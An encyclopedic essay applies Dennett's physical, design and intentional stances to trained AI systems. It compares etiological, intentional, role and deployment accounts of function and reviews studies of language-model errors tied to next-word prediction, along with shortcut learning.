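# Intentional and design stances for explaining what AI systems are for

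## What are the physical, design and intentional stances?

The physical, design and intentional stances are three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) introduced them in the early 1970s, in work on how talk of minds fits into a physical world. Someone taking the physical stance predicts from the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance ignores the material make-up and predicts from what the thing is designed to do. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent and predicts what such an agent would do, given certain beliefs and desires.

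"Intentional" is used here as a technical term, which Dennett took from the German philosopher Franz Brentano. It describes states that are about something, such as a belief that it is raining or a wish for lunch. This meaning is broader than "done on purpose", and Dennett (1971) capitalised the word in *Intentional Systems* to distinguish the two.

### Three ways to make a prediction

Physical-stance predictions are often everyday ones. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, an essay that became a chapter of his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, mentions the cook who knows what happens to a pot left too long on the burner. In principle the method works for everything, since everything is physical. In practice the observer needs to know the object's present state and have enough calculating power to work out what will follow from it, and with complicated objects the observer soon lacks both.

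Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by glancing at its face, without knowing whether a spring, a battery or sunlight drives it. They assume that the clock is designed to ring at the time on the dial and that it works. This is the design stance, and it can be applied in more or less detail. A watchmaker who knows how the gears are arranged can predict more than the owner can, still without knowing which metal they are made of. At every level of detail, the prediction relies on function. An engineer reading a circuit diagram, for example, predicts the circuit's behaviour by assuming that each resistor and transistor performs its assigned task. The design stance also applies to living things, as when a gardener expects heavy pruning to produce denser foliage.

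In Dennett's intentional stance, an observer predicts an object's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. The observer works out what beliefs and then what desires the object ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. The observer works out these beliefs without looking inside the object. The rule is to ascribe all the truths that bear on the object's interests and that its experience has put within reach. For people, the list of desires begins with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. False beliefs need a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, someone may believe a falsehood because he correctly remembers that a clever and honest acquaintance told him so.

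Dennett illustrated how ordinary the intentional stance is with a mouse that sees a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict which way the mouse will go without a theory of mouse brains or a record of its training.

Dennett calls anything that the strategy predicts well an intentional system. In 1971 he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour. By 1981 he required that the behaviour be "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way, and added that people are free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. Philosophers still dispute whether the beliefs ascribed to such a system are real states of it.

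### The chess computer

Dennett's usual example is a chess-playing computer. Suppose it is the computer's turn and its opponent wants to predict its move.

From the physical stance, the opponent would have to establish the state of every component and trace the input energy through the machine until it printed a reply on paper, as computers did in 1971. Dennett called this a pointless and herculean labour but granted that it would work in principle. Random quantum events would cancel out in a digital machine unless somebody had built in a device to amplify them.

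The design stance requires less detail than the physical stance. The opponent can predict the computer's move by carrying out the program's instructions by hand for the position on the board, and the prediction is exact as long as the machine does not break down. The working parts can be described at different levels, as strategy-generators and consequence-testers, as multipliers and dividers, or as transistors and switches. According to Dennett, even in 1971 the best chess programs had grown too complex for their own designers to predict this way. Dennett (2007) returned to the example in a handbook chapter, *Intentional Systems Theory*, and described millions of lines of code streaming through the processor.

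An opponent who takes the intentional stance skips all this calculation and asks which move is most rational, given the machine's goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), its constraints (the rules and the position) and its information. The opponent lists the legal moves and ranks them by merit. The philosopher John Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, supposes 20 or 30 such moves and predicts that the computer will choose one of the best four or so. In 1981 Dennett put the number of moves with anything to be said for them at "perhaps half a dozen". If the computer does choose from the best four and has no favourite among them, a guess among those four is right one time in four, compared with one in 30 for a blind guess among 30 moves. These figures are only illustrative, since neither Zerilli nor Dennett counted how often such predictions come true.

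The quality of the ranking also depends on the person who makes it. Dennett listed the ways it can go wrong: the opponent may misjudge what information or goals the machine has, the position may have no single best move, or the opponent may play worse than the computer. A weak player will often rank a strong program's moves badly, but can still make coarser predictions, such as that the program will not give its queen away for nothing. Dennett makes the same point about people. The stance cannot predict the exact trades a stockbroker will make, but it can support great confidence that he will not buy utilities today.

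Secondary sources sometimes misdate the chess passages. Zerilli quotes the advice to think of chess computers as "rational agents who want to win" and dates it to 1971, page 340, but the 1971 article runs only from page 87 to page 106. The advice comes from the handbook chapter, which Zerilli elsewhere cites as 2009 with the same page numbers. The half-dozen promising moves come from the 1981 essay. In the 1971 chess passage, Dennett wrote only about figuring out the best or most rational move.

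### When the assumptions fail

Each stance simplifies prediction by making an assumption. The physical stance assumes only that the laws of physics hold and that the observer has the facts right. When a prediction fails, the observer can only correct the facts or the calculation, because there is no more basic stance to switch to.

The design stance also assumes that the system is working properly. If an alarm clock is filled with liquid helium, an observer can no longer tell from its dial when it will ring. The observer has to use the physical stance, which is the only one that predicts malfunctions. The physical explanation of a malfunction is often simple, even for a machine whose normal operation can't be predicted from the physical stance. For example, a computer may not respond because nobody has plugged it in.

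The intentional stance also assumes that the system is well designed and so will do what is rational. Its predictions can therefore fail because the system breaks down, or because it works as intended but its design is flawed. When a prediction fails, observers seldom start by concluding that the system is irrational. Dennett says that if a man does something unexpected, people usually first revise what they think he knew (he cannot have heard, he does not speak English) or how much he cares about his various goals.

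They can also do that piecemeal. If a creature infers B from "if A then B" and "A" on some subjects but not others, an observer can replace the general rule of inference with a separate rule for each subject on which the creature reasons correctly. Each such change makes prediction more cumbersome, because beliefs, desires and actions no longer fit together as they should. Eventually the observer is describing how this particular creature happens to work, which is the design stance again.

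The freedom to revise the ascribed beliefs is also the method's main weakness. The behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner suspected that claims about beliefs and desires are empty because they are too easy to fit to any data. Dennett answered with a prediction that could fail. He said that if a thousand American mathematicians were asked for seven times five, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. His answer works for predictions that the observer fixes in advance, but not if the observer adjusts the ascribed beliefs after each surprise until they fit.

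### When a higher stance adds nothing

Dennett raised the objection that his own account threatens to make everything an intentional system. One could describe a lectern, for example, as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and this would correctly predict that it stays put. He replied that the description gives us no predictive power, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

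Ascribing beliefs and desires to an alarm clock is less silly, but it doesn't improve our predictions either. Somebody could say that the clock wants to wake its owner at seven and believes that seven has come, but we can already predict when it will ring from the setting on the dial. The clock does show the value of moving from the physical stance to the design stance, because we can read the dial instead of investigating the mechanism.

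The thermostat is a closer case. One may say that it switches the boiler off as soon as it believes the room has reached the desired temperature. This description gives correct predictions and is useful to a householder with no mechanical knowledge, though an engineer can do without it. Dennett was willing to grant the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, but he then removed most of their content because it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism, connected to other inputs and outputs, would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its "belief" is about this boiler only because somebody connected the two.

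Dennett's thermostat acquires more definite beliefs as he imagines adding an eye that picks out shivering occupants, an ear, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition gives the inner states a larger role and makes the device harder to move to another job. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett offers a different test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many kinds of sensory input, and he finds it incredible that physiology alone would reveal something common and unique to these episodes. They can be united by the description "It was looking for food". The simple thermostat fails this test because one mechanical account of the sensor and the switch already covers every case in which it turns the boiler on.

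Bennett's test is more useful than Dennett's for a borderline case. Dennett's complaint about the lectern depends on what the observer already knew, which differs between the householder and the engineer. Bennett asks whether the lower-level description leaves out something the cases have in common.

### Prediction and explanation

Bennett's test already goes beyond prediction. Even if a stance predicts a system's behaviour well, it may not explain that behaviour.

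Dennett himself denied that the intentional stance could serve as a theory of how minds work, because it presupposes rationality and so cannot explain it. He compared using it to taking out a loan of intelligence. A theorist who says that one part of the brain sends a "message" to another takes out such a loan, because something must now be there to understand the message. The theorist repays it by finding a mechanism that does the job without understanding anything. Dennett considered artificial intelligence research an example of sound borrowing, because it begins with a problem in intentional terms, such as how to get the computer to consider the right information, and ends with a design. He also pointed out that an intentional prediction doesn't rely on any particular picture of the system's design, so its success doesn't confirm one, and a person who correctly predicts the chess computer's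 moves has learned next to nothing about its program.

Prediction without explanation also occurs at the lower levels. Zerilli points out that an observer could predict what a system will do by running an exact copy of it, yet be no closer to understanding why. Zerilli thinks an intentional account can supply part of the missing explanation. The statement that a chess computer moved its knight because it ranked that move above the others, after weighing risks and gains, gives a reason that someone who knows chess can evaluate.

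The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a challenge by imagining Martians who predict people's behaviour from physics alone. Dennett replied that they would still miss something. Suppose a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors, and the Martians correctly predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone. He could have placed the order with countless other movements, or another broker could have placed it, and the market would have gone on as before. A list of particle motions does not show which differences mattered. This is a good argument that the physical account leaves out a generalisation, but it does not establish that beliefs and desires are the causes inside the broker's head, which would take a different kind of evidence.

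### Machine learning terms

People wrote the program for Dennett's chess computer. In machine learning, developers instead set up a general scheme of calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure uses data to set them. Zerilli describes a small neural network for parole decisions that takes in 80 facts about an offender and passes them through layers of 10, 40 and 4 units. If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, these connections alone account for 1,360 parameters, while large models have billions.

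The training objective is the quantity that training adjusts the parameters to improve. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, the objective is typically agreement with labels that people have supplied. To build a classifier that tells dogs from cats, developers collect labelled pictures, train the system to match the labels, and then test it on new pictures. In reinforcement learning, the system produces an action or an answer, a person or a program gives that output a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

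Given some text, a large language model calculates the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training a model only to predict the next token, on an enormous quantity of writing, produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user supplies. Developers then usually train it further, with sample replies and rewards, to make a chat model that answers in the role of an assistant. If they also connect the model to tools, so that it can run code or search the web over many steps and receive the results as new input, engineers call the whole system an agent. Dennett's intentional stance means treating a system as a rational agent in order to predict its behavior, and one cannot tell from the engineers' label whether this will predict the product's behavior well.

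*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an essay in Dennett's memory, observes that researchers already use the vocabulary of mental states throughout their experiments on language models, which is not how programmers treat other software. It argues that researchers lack a theory to justify this vocabulary.

The design stance is also hard to apply to these systems, because no engineer gave a network's individual parameters their tasks in the way that a radio's designer gives tasks to its resistors. Anyone who has the parameters can in principle calculate the network's output exactly, just as the chess player could work through the program by hand, and Zerilli accepts the description of such a network as a "mathematical glass box". But the calculation does not reveal what any part of the network is for.

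## What is a trained AI system for?

No engineer assigned tasks to the parameters of a neural network, so anyone taking the design stance towards it needs another way to establish what its parts are for. The same question arises for the whole system, because developers may train it on one task and a company may deploy it for another.

Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes it the heart's function to pump blood, or a corkscrew's to open bottles. Some trace functions to a thing's history, some to people's intentions, and some to the contribution a part makes to the whole. These views mostly imply the same functions for hearts and corkscrews, but they often imply different ones for trained networks. When they do, they also differ on when a network is malfunctioning, since a thing can malfunction only if there is something it is supposed to do.

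### Functions from history

A thing's etiological function is the effect for which some past process selected or stabilised it. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a book on how AI systems could have meaningful states, gives the standard example of the heart. Its function is to pump blood because natural selection favoured hearts for doing so. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but the noise did not help our ancestors survive, so a heart that thumps loudly and pumps weakly is malfunctioning. A heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping, because disease does not change its history.

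The philosopher Ruth Millikan worked out an account of this kind in 1984. Later writers, including Justin Garson and Nicholas Shea, extended it to historical processes other than natural selection, such as learning from feedback within one lifetime. Without that extension, the account would hardly apply to machine learning.

Millikan and Shea also use functions to explain how a state inside an animal or a machine can represent something, and represent it wrongly. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, gives an example from the visual cortex. Evolution selected certain neurons because their activity carries information about edges in the scene. If such a neuron fires where there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene, because detecting edges is what it is supposed to do. Smoke also carries information about fire, but it can't misrepresent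 fire, because no process selected it for carrying that information.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), apply the etiological account to language models. During training, gradient descent calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss, a measure of how badly the model did on the training data, and then shifts the parameters to lower it. After many repetitions, arrangements of parameters that reduce the loss tend to remain, and the procedure changes the others. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that an arrangement's function depends on its role in lowering the loss, much as a biological trait's function depends on why natural selection favoured it.

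They admit that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent moves straight towards a lower loss. They don't think this matters, because both processes make it possible to distinguish normal from abnormal pursuit of a goal. It seems more serious that natural selection sorts a population of competing organisms, while gradient descent keeps adjusting a single network. Coelho Mollo and Millière are less confident that training is selection in the relevant sense. But they point out that AI developers select among designs, as the makers of other artefacts do, and that on Shea's view learning may be enough without selection.

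A component of a trained model has an etiological function only if it survived training because of something it did. One of the clearer cases is Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the rules or the board. Goldstein and Levinstein report that a separate program could use the model's internal activity to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers edited this activity, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. In a 2026 blog post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model of this kind may come to track the board because doing so helps it predict the next move. That would give the activity an etiological function. The editing experiment shows only what the activity does in the finished model, so the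 claim about why training preserved it is a further, though plausible, inference.

*Making AI Intelligible* recounts a general problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised for basing functions on history. Suppose that, where frogs live, all flies are small dark flying things and vice versa. A frog that catches one catches the other, so the history of selection can't settle which the frog's visual state is for detecting. Writers on AI describe such cases differently. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* follows the philosopher Karen Neander in holding that a toad's state represents small, dark, moving objects. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper on what gives AI systems' states their meaning, describes a frog whose state represents flies.

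For a language model, the corresponding question is whether its states are for tracking what people write or what is true. The two usually coincide, at least in reliable texts. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) questions whether pre-training, the phase in which a model learns to predict missing words, gives the model any function directed at things in the world. The paper also discusses Coelho Mollo and Millière's suggestion that a model might learn domain-specific standards of correctness, such as the rules of a game, if its training text records enough play.

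### Functions from intentions and from roles

The first corkscrew was for opening bottles because its maker intended it for that. It didn't need a history of selection to have this function. AI systems are artefacts too, so one might expect their functions to come from intentions in the same way. This account is easy to apply to a whole system, because a company that offers a translation program can say that it is for translating.

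Hurshman (2024), in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?*, denies that the components of opaque neural networks have functions derived from intentions. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* summarises his argument as being that engineers lack the required beliefs about what individual components do. A clockmaker can intend a spring to drive the hands because he believes that it will, but an engineer who trains a network usually has no beliefs about a particular unit in the fifth layer, and so cannot intend it to do anything in particular.

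The argument doesn't apply to everything inside the network. Engineers do have beliefs about the general layout, for example that a mechanism called self-attention lets the model use earlier words when it processes a later one. They can intend self-attention to do this without knowing what any particular piece of it will learn. Developers can also acquire the belief that Hurshman requires later, if researchers discover what a component does and the developers then keep it for that reason. But it would be odd if a component that had always worked the same way acquired its function only when people learned what it did.

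Robert Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, gave an account of function that doesn't depend on intentions or history. An investigator picks a capacity of the whole system and explains it by what the parts contribute. Each part's contribution is its role function. A heart's pumping contributes to circulation, and its noise contributes to a doctor's ability to diagnose heart disease, so pumping and making a noise are both role functions, relative to different capacities.

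Researchers can find role functions in a neural network by experiment. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how this works with grammatical number. A model given "I ate these" should rate "apples" as a more likely next word than "apple". If researchers find activity that seems to encode the plural, they can change it to encode the singular and see whether "apple" becomes more likely. If it does, the activity contributes to the model's capacity to write grammatical English.

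Such an experiment doesn't require an opinion about what anyone intended. But a role function doesn't set a standard for working properly. If the activity starts to encode the singular instead of the plural, its role has changed, and nothing in Cummins's account makes the new role worse than the old one. That is a serious gap for an engineer who wants to know which parts are faulty.

### Deployment functions

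*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* tries to base the missing standard on human intentions, without requiring anyone to have beliefs about components. It starts with the whole AI system, which has a deployment function to do something if agents design, deploy or use it to do that thing. For example, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if developers trained it on another task, such as predicting the next token.

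Components get their functions from the system's function. Whatever a component does that contributes to the system's deployment function is the component's own deployment function, even if nobody knows the component exists.

The paper illustrates this with ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Certain minerals in the concrete form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but they wanted concrete that would withstand the sea, and the minerals helped it do so. The paper concludes that forming the structures was a function of the minerals. In the same way, a component of a neural network could have the function of carrying information about some topic because doing so helps the chatbot answer questions.

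This is a good answer to Hurshman, because it shows how an intention about the whole can determine the function of a part. It is weaker as an argument against the etiological account. Roman builders may have kept using the recipe because what they built with it lasted. If so, the minerals also had a history that could give them a function. The accounts would differ over the first batch ever poured, whose minerals already had their function on the deployment account but not yet on the etiological one. The deployment account seems right about the first batch, for the same reason it seems right about the first corkscrew.

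A component's deployment function is essentially a role function, except that the component must contribute to something the system is supposed to do, rather than to any capacity that interests an investigator. This restriction gives the paper a standard for judging components. A component malfunctions when it fails to make its "characteristic contribution", and one whose function is to carry information about something misrepresents that thing when the information is wrong.

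"Characteristic" in this definition has to refer to what a component usually does. If only actual contributions counted, a component that failed to contribute would have no function and so could not malfunction. The definition therefore covers a component that usually succeeds and sometimes fails, but it does not obviously cover one that has never succeeded. The etiological account handles such cases more easily in biology, since an animal born with a defective heart has ancestors whose hearts pumped.

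### A chatbot that repeats a common mistake

Suppose developers train a language model only to predict the next token, and a company deploys it as a chatbot for factual questions. A user asks how much of their brains people use. The chatbot replies that they use only ten per cent, a popular myth that also appears in its training text. The answer is false on every account of function, but whether the chatbot is malfunctioning depends on the account.

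On the etiological account, a model that repeats a common myth is not malfunctioning, because training rewarded it for matching text that contained the myth. Suppose that eight out of ten training passages on a question repeat the myth and two correct it. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what came next. A model that gives the myth a probability of 0.8 and the correction 0.2 has an average loss of about 0.50 over these passages. A model that gives the myth only 0.1 and the correction 0.9 has an average loss of about 1.86, so training would push it towards the first model. Fodor's difficulty is also less of a problem here, because the text and the truth differ, and training favoured the text.

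Unlike this chatbot, most are also fine-tuned, which means their developers train them further to be helpful, harmless and accurate. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that when fine-tuning selects internal states because they lead to more accurate answers, success depends on how the world is, and the states can acquire the function of carrying information about the world. A fine-tuned chatbot that repeats the myth may therefore be malfunctioning even on the etiological account, depending on what the fine-tuning rewarded. If the people who rated the answers believed the myth, they rewarded it, and the states that produce it are doing what they were selected to do, even though the developers wanted accuracy.

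On the deployment account, the chatbot failed at its function regardless of how its developers trained it, because the company deployed it to answer factual questions and it answered one wrongly. Identifying the component at fault is harder. Some component may have retrieved the most common statement about brains, as it does for every other topic, and this usually helps the chatbot answer correctly. If the component's function is to retrieve common statements, it worked properly even though the system failed, but if its function is to carry information about brains, it malfunctioned. Nothing in the definition determines which description to use, so the deployment account also has a version of Fodor's problem.

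On Cummins's account, nothing malfunctions when the network repeats a popular myth. One can explain how its parts together produce the myth in the same way as one explains how they produce true answers about other topics. An investigator could even choose to explain the network's capacity to repeat popular myths, and would find that the parts contribute to it very well.

The deployment verdict is the one the company and its customers need, since they are entitled to complain about the answer without knowing how the model was made. But reaching it requires knowing what the chatbot is deployed for, which is not always clear.

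### Conflicting users and misuse

A system has a deployment function if people design, deploy or use it for that purpose, and any one of the three is enough. Suppose a quiz writer uses the same chatbot to collect popular misconceptions. By this definition, the chatbot has two functions, answering factual questions and supplying misconceptions, and its answer about brains fails at the first but succeeds at the second.

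This need not be a contradiction. A function could be relative to a person, so that the chatbot malfunctions for the company's ordinary customers and works properly for the quiz writer. Anyone who makes a design-stance prediction would then have to say whose purpose it relies on. Alternatively, the developer's or the deployer's purpose could count for more than a single user's. The definition includes neither option, and ranking the purposes would need a justification. If a company intends its chatbot to sell its products, but every customer uses it to get impartial advice, it isn't obvious that the company's purpose should decide what counts as a malfunction.

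Misuse is a harder case. If a swindler uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, then by the definition writing them is one of its functions, and it fails at that function when it refuses. Most people would say that a chatbot that refuses is working as it should, and so would its developers, who may have trained it to refuse. If fine-tuning selected the refusals, the etiological account gives this result directly.

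A defender of deployment functions could reply that the refusal is a malfunction only relative to the swindler's purpose, so nobody else needs to care about it. That is consistent, but it makes "malfunction" a rather weak word. The defender could instead exclude one-off and unauthorised uses, and count only those that explain why people keep making and offering the product. This would deal with the swindler, but it would make function depend on history again, this time the product's history with its makers and customers rather than the history of its parameters during training.

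### Why a component is there

An etiological function explains why a component is there, which a deployment function alone does not. Suppose developers adapt a model trained partly on chess games and deploy it to summarise medical records. If some component tracks positions on a chessboard and never affects a summary, it has no deployment function. The network still contains it because it once helped the model predict chess moves.

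*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* gives a reason not to worry much about this. Researchers who look for representations inside AI systems mostly want to predict failures, correct them, and build models that serve people better. According to the paper, these aims are "largely ahistorical", and the researchers judge success by the tasks people now use the system for, so deployment functions fit these aims better than functions fixed by training.

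The paper is right that a component's present contribution matters most to someone who wants to change what the system does. It is less convincing about predicting failures. The chatbot's training history explains its mistake about brains. The myth was common in the training text, and a researcher who knows this also knows to look for other common myths. The answer counts as a failure because of the chatbot's deployment function, but the researcher can't work out from that function where further failures are likely.

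Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the related possibility that when a system combines a language model with other parts, such as external memory or tools, different components might acquire their content through different histories, functions and roles in the larger system. If so, looking for one source of function for the whole product would be a mistake. The company's intentions could determine what the system is supposed to do, while the training history explains why a particular part behaves as it does.

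### "Just a text predictor"

*Making the “stance” explicit*, an online essay about Dennett's three stances, analyses the common dismissive remark that a language model is "just a text predictor" as a claim from the design stance. The "text predictor" part is correct, since developers made GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, to predict the next token. The word "just" is the problem, because it implies that no other way of explaining the model is worth considering.

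The remark treats the etiological function of a base model as the only function. This is nearly right for a base model that nobody has trained further or put to use. For a chatbot, it leaves out the fine-tuning, which is part of the chatbot's history, and the company's purpose in deploying it. Someone who insisted on "just" would have to call the answer about brains good if it matched the training text, and customers who wanted to know about brains would have no reason to agree.

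Calling a language model just a text predictor also tends to confuse the function of the whole with the functions of its parts. Natural selection favours traits that help organisms survive and reproduce. The heart helps by pumping blood, and calling it just a reproducer would leave out that more specific function. Similarly, a model that training selected for predicting text could contain parts with more specific functions, such as keeping track of an Othello board.

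Some argue that language models cannot represent the world because developers only trained them to predict words. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world could be a means of predicting the next word. They also reply that the argument would call human cognition into question, that representation could emerge without being the aim of training, and that experiments on the insides of models have found structures the argument cannot accommodate. The appeal to emergence is the weakest reply because it only points to a possibility. The experimental reply is the strongest, but how much it supports depends on the case. Othello-GPT shows that a text predictor can keep track of the board in a game with exact rules, but it does not show that a chatbot keeps track of the facts about brains.

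None of this implies that a text predictor wants to predict text, since having a function is different from having a goal. *Making the "stance" explicit* finds that saying a base model "wants" to minimise its prediction error adds nothing to the design stance. The design-stance description may be informative enough on its own. It explains, after the fact, why the chatbot repeated a myth about brains, although someone who knew only the training objective might not have been able to predict the mistake.

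## Does knowing what a system was trained for predict its behaviour?

Someone taking the design stance can predict a chatbot's answers from its deployment function, which suggests that they will be true, or from its training objective, which suggests that they will resemble the training text. The training objective explained why the model repeated the myth about brains, but it is harder to use the objective to predict which mistakes a model will make.

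In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried to predict how language models behave from what they are trained to do, which is autoregression, or predicting each next word from the words before it. They borrowed their method from the study of animals and people. Clark's nutcracker, for example, buries thousands of seeds a year and finds them again months later, so one would expect it to have a good memory for places. It does do better on spatial memory tests than the scrub jay, a related bird that depends much less on buried seeds.

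### From next-word prediction to likely errors

McCoy and colleagues describe the problem a language model has to solve by its training task, training data and architecture, which for the models they studied were next-word prediction, Internet text and a neural network. Neural networks pick up statistical regularities, in this case those of word sequences on the Internet. The researchers therefore predicted that the models' accuracy would depend on three probabilities, even in tasks where a simple rule determines the answer and probability should be irrelevant.

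Task probability is how likely a random piece of text is to illustrate the task. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Members of online forums often use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers, while hardly anyone uses a shift of 2. The two ciphers are equally complex, but a model's training text contains many more examples of rot-13, so the model should be better at it.

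Output probability is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text, whatever the question. The argument for its influence uses Bayes' rule, by which

P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output).

When a model decodes a cipher, P(input | output) measures how well a candidate sentence fits the enciphered text, and P(output) measures how common that sentence is. If the model had mastered the cipher, P(input | output) would be zero for every sentence except the correct one, and P(output) would make no difference. But a network's estimates are rarely that exact, so several candidates remain possible, and the model will tend to choose a common one.

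Suppose a message in rot-13 ends with "bjy", which stands for "owl", and the model has already decoded "Are they now building a bridge of their". An imperfect model might give "bjy" a probability of 0.6 if the word is "owl" and 0.1 if it is "own". If "own" is a hundred times as likely as "owl" at this point in the sentence, multiplying these probabilities by how likely each word is favours "own" by 10 to 0.6. The numbers are invented, but GPT-4 made exactly this mistake. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the model's behaviour should look as if it carried out this calculation, not that it does so internally.

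Input probability is how likely the text in the question is. It should matter less than output probability, because it matters only when the model must have seen that particular input before. Recalling a person's birthday is an extreme case, since nobody can work it out from the name.

### Ciphers, acronyms and sorting

McCoy and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. These included reversing a list of words, counting, multiplying, sorting, forming acronyms, translating into Pig Latin and giving the birthdays of public figures. The scores are too old to be a good guide to what current models can do, but they are still evidence about the method of prediction.

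To vary output probability, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news service. They made a less probable set by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and an even less probable set by shuffling the words of those sentences. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 per cent of the original sentences from rot-13, but only 13 per cent of the shuffled ones. Its accuracy at putting reversed sentences back in order fell from 97 to 53 per cent.

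A more demanding test changed a single word in each news sentence to a similar but implausible word, as in the bridge example. This time the theory predicted both that the models would make mistakes and which wrong answer they would give. Both models produced the plausible original more often than the correct, altered sentence.

The effect of task probability was often larger. These are some of GPT-4's scores on pairs of tasks, one common in Internet text and the other rare:

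| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 13: 51% | Shift of 2: 2% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters: 76% | From second letters: 3% |
| Apply a linear function | Multiply by 9/5, add 32: 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31: 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse alphabetical order: 32% |

The common linear function converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the rare one has no special use. Some of the rare tasks may simply be harder, but that is not a plausible explanation for the cipher results, because GPT-4 scored 82 per cent with a shift of 1, 2 per cent with a shift of 2 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3. As a control, GPT-4 was also asked to sort numbers in ascending and descending order, which web pages mention about equally often. It did almost equally well at both (82 and 80 per cent).

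Input probability had a weaker and less regular effect, as predicted. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21 per cent of ordinary sentences in rot-13 and 11 per cent of shuffled ones, but the effect was not significant when it reversed sentences, translated them into Pig Latin or formed acronyms. In two of the counting tests, the less probable inputs were unexpectedly slightly easier. The effect was strong for birthdays, as expected, with GPT-4 99 per cent accurate for the most frequently mentioned people and 23 per cent accurate for the least.

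This is a good record for predictions that required no access to the inside of the models. Ordinary testing would probably have missed these failures, because a developer testing rot-13 decoding would naturally encipher normal sentences, which are the easy ones. Asking the model would not have helped either. When the researchers collected fifteen wrong answers from GPT-4 and asked it to rate the difficulty of each question from 1 to 10, it answered 1 every time.

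The predictions depended on more than the training objective. One cannot infer from the objective of predicting the next word that rot-13 is common, so McCoy and colleagues counted examples in public collections of web text, as a substitute for training data they could not see. They also left out the later training that makes a model follow instructions. The results fit their explanation but do not prove that next-word prediction causes the errors, since people also tend to replace implausible sentences with plausible ones and get better at familiar tasks with practice. Isolating the effect of the objective would require training similar models on the same text with different objectives, though that experiment is not needed just to predict where GPT-4 will go wrong.

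### Models trained to reason

Since 2024, developers have also used reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. They reward a model for solving problems by first writing a chain of thought, a text in which it works through the problem. If the 2023 errors came from next-word prediction, this additional training might remove them.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first model optimized for reasoning. It decoded 92 per cent of the most probable sentences from rot-13 and 47 per cent of the least probable. It did much better than GPT-4 on both groups, but the gap between its two scores was 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

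The difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared with o1, which scored about as well on the rare variants as on the common ones in the original versions of five tasks. But many of these scores were close to 100 per cent, leaving little room for a difference. The researchers therefore made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with the letter "i", o1 was again clearly better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It was also better at decoding a shift of 13 than a shift of 12 when the hidden sentences were less probable.

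Some of the difference between common and rare tasks now appeared in the number of tokens o1 used rather than in its accuracy. OpenAI did not show users o1's chain of thought but did report its length in tokens. The model formed acronyms from first letters with 100 per cent accuracy and from second letters with 99.9 per cent, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. It also used more tokens for the rarer cipher, though hardly any more for the other three rare tasks.

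McCoy and colleagues regard these results as support for their approach. Training for reasoning should make o1 better at tasks with a clear procedure, and earlier training on text should leave some sensitivity to probability. Both happened. However, an account based on two training objectives is easier to fit to the results than an account based on one. This account predicts the direction of the difference but not its size, because it does not specify how much each kind of training contributes. It would therefore have fit a large remaining effect as well as a small one.

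### Shortcut learning

A trained system can also do well on its training objective without doing what its designers intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions.

Researchers trained a small network to sort pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the connection between shape and position, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned where the shapes appeared instead of what they looked like.

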